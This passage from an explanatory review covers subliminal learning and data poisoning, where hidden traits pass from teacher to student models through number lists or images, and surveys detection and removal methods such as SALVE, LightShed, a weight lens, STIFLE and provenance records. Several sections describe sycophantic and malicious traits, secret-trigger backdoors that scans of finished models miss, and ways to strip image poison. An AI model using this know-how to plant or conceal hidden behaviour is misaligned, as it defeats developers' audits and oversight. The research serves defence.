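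The drop occurs because each model has its own style. An unbiased copy of the teacher shares the teacher's style, so subtracting its answers leaves mainly the bias. Subtracting another model's answers leaves the difference in style as well. The teachers also expressed the same bias differently. For the United Kingdom, the words closest to GPT-4.1's dataset included "telly" and "bloke", while those closest to Gemma's included "Antiques" and "Pub".

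The method finds a topic but not an opinion about it, so a dataset that criticises Catholicism could have the same signature as one that praises it. It also confuses similar subjects, such as Reagan and Stalin. The test only included datasets that had a single bias and came entirely from the biased teacher. The method relies on wording that is somewhat related to the topic, so it would probably fail on number lists, which have no meaning for Sentence-BERT to represent.

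### Putting a dataset's effect into words

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to recover the trait from the numbers themselves. They keep the model's weights fixed and look for an instruction that makes the dataset as probable as possible. If s* is the instruction the teacher followed and s is a candidate, the expected training loss is

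L(s) = H + KL(p(answers | s*) ‖ p(answers | s))

H measures the randomness of the teacher's answers and does not depend on s. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the candidate's predictions are from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two sets of predictions match, so with enough data no instruction fits better than the teacher's own.

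Trying every possible instruction would take far too long, so Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first learns a soft prompt, a sequence of 128 lists of numbers that takes the place of the words in an instruction. Gradient descent can adjust these numbers smoothly, which it cannot do with words. SALVE then asks the same model to repeat its instructions in plain language. It samples 64 possible first sentences, tests each on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss. It repeats the process for up to 12 rounds, sampling 16 continuations of each of the four.

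Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from copies of Qwen2.5-7B that they had told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They also gave each recovered instruction to an untrained copy of the model and asked for its favourite animal.

| Instruction | Loss on the number lists | Model names the teacher's animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% |
| Recovered by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% |
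| Recovered by swapping one token at a time | 0.470 | 7% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | 5% |

SALVE's instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also put soft prompts into words succeeded in seven, and the other methods succeeded in none. Swapping tokens lowered the loss but produced gibberish.

Two Llama students hardly changed their preferences after standard LoRA training, but SALVE could still usually identify the animal from their teachers' lists. The preferences did transfer when Hu and colleagues appended 16 meaningless tokens to the students' instructions or trained only the numbers that represent their input tokens. A developer who tests one student and finds nothing therefore can't assume the dataset will be harmless under other training settings.

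When Hu and colleagues diluted the lists with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same point as the mixture began to change a student's preference. SALVE was much less reliable with steered teachers. In about a third of those runs, its candidates included an instruction that named the animal, but it selected another that fitted the data better. A short instruction may not fully describe how a change inside the teacher affects its output.

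They also tried datasets selected from existing preference data to make models flatter users or behave maliciously. For almost all the student models, at least one of three runs recovered an instruction from which another language model could predict the trait. Randomly selected data almost never led to such a prediction. However, one run on the flattery data recovered only an instruction to use a playful tone and plenty of punctuation.

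SALVE needs the dataset and the weights of a model that responds to the dataset's signal, but it doesn't need clean data or a guess about the trait. Hu and colleagues tested it only on text. An image version seems feasible because textual inversion already learns a soft prompt from pictures. Some image generators also encode prompts with a language model, which might describe the learned prompt in words.

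### Compression, re-encoding and denoising

Developers can also try to remove a signal without identifying it. Compression removes some faint signals, and an autoencoder erased the Recipe watermark. Poisoned pictures often need stronger treatment. Noisy upscaling, for example, adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through a program that removes noise and increases the resolution. According to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), the upscaler does not remove the poison unless the user adds noise first. The paper's own method uses general-purpose image models such as FLUX as denoisers.

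Martin and colleagues describe another method, IMPRESS, which searches for a picture that is close to the suspect one and that an autoencoder can reproduce almost unchanged. The autoencoder usually changes a picture more if it contains a carefully tuned pattern, so the search tends to remove the pattern. Researchers disagree about how well this works against Glaze. The result of noisy upscaling depends on the artwork, because flat areas of colour are easy to clean and busy textures hide the changes better.

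In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find and remove poison. They created poisoned versions of pictures with tools such as Nightshade, which anyone can download. The network learns to ignore what a picture shows and output only the added pattern. If that output contains more than a set amount of information, the program flags the picture and subtracts the pattern.

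LightShed flagged 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and no unaltered ones. A single network could recognise several kinds of poison. Such detection helps developers avoid poisoned data, but it also helps those who want to train on artists' work without permission. Hanna Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used this way.

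LightShed's accuracy depends on being able to create the poison. A biased generator's picture of an apple has no clean original to subtract from it. A developer with both the biased generator and its base model could produce matching pairs by giving them the same prompt and starting noise, but with that access they could test the generator directly. A denoiser that needs no pairs might remove a faint pattern, but it would probably not change the colours and layout, which could also carry a preference for bananas.

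Small changes to text can destroy the signal. Hadley and Gultepe cite experiments in which transfer failed after researchers shuffled the numbers in each answer or paraphrased the data. But the paraphrasing model must not share the bias, because a biased teacher model in Gisler and colleagues' work passed on its preference through faithful paraphrases. Paraphrasing is also less reliable against biases that pass between model families, because these biases are more likely to depend on the text's meaning.

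### Can a signal steer a model and stay undetectable?

The failure of so many filters raises the question of whether a signal could steer a model while remaining undetectable in principle. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) use a precise cryptographic definition. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the secret key can distinguish marked from unmarked output in a feasible amount of computing time, even by choosing prompts and adapting them to earlier answers. They show how to build such a watermark if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that such functions exist.

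Gunn, Zhao and Song did the same for pictures in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024). Their watermark, PRC, is one of those Meintz and colleagues tested, and it uses a secret code to choose a diffusion model's starting noise. Existing removal tools could not erase it without noticeably damaging the picture. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that similar codes for text can survive the replacement or deletion of a constant share of the symbols, whereas Christ and colleagues' original scheme withstands very little editing.

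A limit on steering follows from the definition, although this is an inference and not a result from these papers. Let M be a set of marked outputs and C a set of clean ones. If A is any feasible procedure that works without the key and answers yes or no, undetectability requires that

|P(A answers yes on M) − P(A answers yes on C)| ≈ 0

One such procedure is to train a model on the data, ask for its favourite animal and return yes if it names the owl. Training and questioning a model are both feasible without the key. If the mark made the model noticeably more likely to name the owl, the procedure would return yes more often on M than on C, and the mark would be detectable. An undetectable watermark therefore cannot cause any change in the model's behaviour that a feasible test could reveal without the key.

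The argument rules out the watermark steering the new model, but the watermark may still survive there, because its detector uses the key. The argument also implies that the signal in the owl lists must be detectable. Inspecting the lists did not reveal it, but training a student model on them does, because the student's answers change.

This guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds, because "feasible" in cryptography covers any computation that isn't astronomically large, including a pretraining run that costs many millions of dollars. A developer could instead fine-tune a small copy on a sample of the data, but might miss an effect that is weak or needs the full dataset. The test also requires a suitable model. Number lists mostly affect students that share the teacher's base model, so a developer without that model's weights may be unable to detect the signal, much as if they lacked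 a secret key.

The argument also depends on having clean output from the same source. Without it, a developer cannot know how often the trained model would have named owls anyway. A comparison with another model's output would also reflect differences in style, as it did for Jürß and Liò.

The argument does not apply to a secret trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a sequence of eight tokens that the attacker drew at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 4 × 10³⁷ such sequences, so a tester would need to know the attacker's secret to test the right one. The definition therefore does not rule out data that install a backdoor only the attacker can trigger and that look clean to everyone else.

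### What a behavioural test costs

Even for a known trait with no trigger, small changes take many answers to detect. Suppose a model trained on clean data names the owl in 5% of its answers, and one trained on suspect data does so in 6%. The usual formula gives the number of independent answers needed from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

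n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150

The first number in brackets sets the significance level, and the second sets the chance of detecting a real difference. By the same formula, about 30 pictures per model would be enough to detect the difference between 2.1% and 25.6% in the banana experiment.

Repeated answers to the same question are not fully independent, so the developer also needs many different questions. With 8,150 answers, the developer can show only that two particular models differ. Training the same model twice on equivalent data can produce a small difference by chance, as Kim and colleagues found with their neutral groups, so the developer would also need several training runs on each dataset.

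Testing takes far more answers when the developer doesn't know which trait to look for. A developer who tests 1,000 possible traits at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at about 5% requires a much stricter threshold, which raises the number of answers needed to about 25,000 per model for each trait. If each trait needs its own questions, that comes to 25 million answers per model, and the test can still find only the traits on the developer's list.

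### Reading the trait from the weights

Examining the weights can replace many of these questions. In their study of number lists and image generation, Amjith and colleagues introduced a method called the weight lens. For each candidate word w, they take the average of the base model's activations at the end of four phrases such as "This is a cat". They then subtract the average for the other candidates, which leaves a direction τ that represents the word. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to one of the weight matrices, the word's score is

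s(w) = the sum over matrices of ‖τᵀΔW‖²

Amjith and colleagues scored 12,688 English words for each of 30 students that had acquired a preference for an animal or a colour. A high score means that fine-tuning made a large change in the direction of that word. The right word came first for 24 students and was in the top ten for all 30. Of the other six, the five whose teachers preferred cats had "kitten" first, and one that preferred teal had "turquoise". The lens also found colours that had not shown up in generated pictures.

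The lens did better than asking the students directly. Among 30 possible answers, it ranked the right one first for 25 students. Ranking the answers by how much their log-probability had risen since fine-tuning put the right one first for only five. Often a related answer had gained more, such as "hawk" when the right answer was "eagle".

Some word always ranks first, even for a student with no acquired trait, so the lens's scores need a baseline. Amjith and colleagues measured how unusual each student's scores were relative to those of ten students trained on unbiased numbers, and this separated the two groups almost perfectly. The lens requires the base model and the fine-tuned weights but not the training data. It can find only traits that a word or short phrase on its list can describe, and the list might not have one for a tendency to give careless safety advice.

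Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed a method called STIFLE that needs no list of words. It assumes that a teacher leaves its trait in everything it writes, whereas the skills a student learns vary from task to task. The developer collects datasets for several tasks from one teacher, fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each and records the change in weights, Δ₁ to Δₘ. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the table of how the changes vary and covary across tasks, the estimated trait direction is

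û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

When two directions vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the average change in each by its variance. Suppose three students change by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the trait's direction and by 2, 4 and 6 in the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so it points mostly towards the skill. Dividing by the variances, 0.02 and about 2.67, gives 50 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

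To get enough tasks, Egan and colleagues tested eight new ways of transmitting an animal preference. Five used lists of colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The other three used reasoning about everyday questions, summaries of news stories, and worked maths solutions, which Cloud and colleagues had previously used to transmit misalignment. All eight could transmit a preference, but not always for every animal. Lists of names worked for all nine animals tested, while summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly and one for giraffes not at all.

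With numbers and computer code, this gave ten students per animal. Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine of them and tested it on the tenth by replacing its change Δ with

Δ − α(Δ · û)û

Setting α to 1 removes the entire component along û. In the tests, some α between 0 and 1 removed the preference while the student still did its task about as well as before. Values from about 5 to 8 damaged the model but made it mention the animal even when asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?". A developer could therefore discover an unknown trait by increasing α and reading the answers.

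STIFLE always returns a direction, and a person has to interpret it because it may represent a harmless habit of the teacher. The experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, and the teachers followed the same instruction on every task. STIFLE assumes that a trait is consistent, which might not hold for a trait that the teacher shows only under certain conditions. The principle does not depend on text, so it might work for an image generator if the developer can get several different sets of images from the same biased teacher.

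### Traits that appear only under certain conditions

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, compared audits on three kinds of trait and found that no single audit worked for all three. The first trait was the ability to recognise digits, learned from a teacher's auxiliary outputs on random noise, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiment. Before training a student, Madl calculated the cosine between the direction of its first training step and the direction in which the teacher's weights had moved. Across 54 kinds of noise, this cosine had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's accuracy after training. For noise with very fine detail, the calculation predicted 81.5% accuracy and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected such noise to teach it little.

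The second kind of trait was a preference for one word, such as "seven". Madl left that word out of the student's training loss, but its probability still rose to about 50% in one model because the student learned from related words such as "eight" and "nine". The early calculation was much less useful for these traits. In one model it separated the traits that transferred from those that did not, but in another it did no better than chance.

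Scanning the finished student worked far better. The scan compares each token's probability with its probability in about 30 students trained without the trait, and flags the token whose probability has risen most. It distinguished biased from unbiased students almost perfectly in two model families. Madl then edited the weights that produce the favoured word, so that raising the probability of related words no longer made the favoured word more likely. This reduced the word's probability to below 0.1% without affecting ordinary text, while a random edit of the same size had no effect.

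The third kind was behaviour that depends on the situation. Madl trained a teacher to agree with a user's factual claims even when they were false, then removed words of agreement and correction from the student's training loss. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. The scan detected something unusual, but editing the tokens it flagged did not change the behaviour.

| Trait | Check before training | Scan of the finished model | Repair |
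|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | Predicts transfer well | Not tested | Not tested |
| Preferring one word | Unreliable | Identifies the word | Edit that word's output weights |
| Agreeing with false claims | Weak signal | Detects a change but not the behaviour | None found |

Storing the weights at lower precision during training had similar results. It cut the word preference from 51% to 4% in one model and from 79% to 16% in another, but barely affected the tendency to agree with false claims.

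Madl also trained students to refuse restricted requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The audit searched for this backdoor by optimising a soft prompt to make the model comply without the trigger. Early in the search, one backdoored student complied at a rate of 0.31, compared with an average of 0.78 for clean students, so it looked safer. In a second model family, the backdoored student fell within the normal range.

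Most of these models had only about a billion weights, and the audit did not search for the trigger. The training prompts also contained the trigger, so a developer who had kept them might have noticed an odd recurring string. The results are strong evidence against relying only on a scan of the finished model, but they do not show that a search of the training data would miss the backdoor.

### Records of where the data came from

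Madl concludes that developers should control how they train models, including which teacher models they use, because checks on a finished model can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A useful record would list the model that produced each item, its version and base model, the instructions it followed and any filter applied afterwards. It would also have to include models that only selected or captioned items, since Kim and colleagues passed on a preference by choosing among near-identical photographs.

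Such a record makes several of the other methods possible. A developer who knows the teacher can generate clean answers with an unbiased copy of it, which gave Jürß and Liò their best results. To use STIFLE, a developer must know which datasets came from the same teacher. A developer who knows the teacher's base model can check whether the student shares it, and therefore whether a preference in the teacher is likely to transfer. If someone later discovers a flaw in a teacher, developers can also use the record to find every model trained on that teacher's output, even if nobody can find the signal in the data.

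A company that generates its own training data can easily keep these records. Pictures and text from the web usually arrive without them, and a file's metadata can be missing or false. A watermark or a fingerprint test like Livne and colleagues' can often identify the generator. But the fingerprint test tends to confuse an unfamiliar fine-tuned generator with related ones, so a picture from a generator with a preference for bananas could appear to come from the version without that preference.
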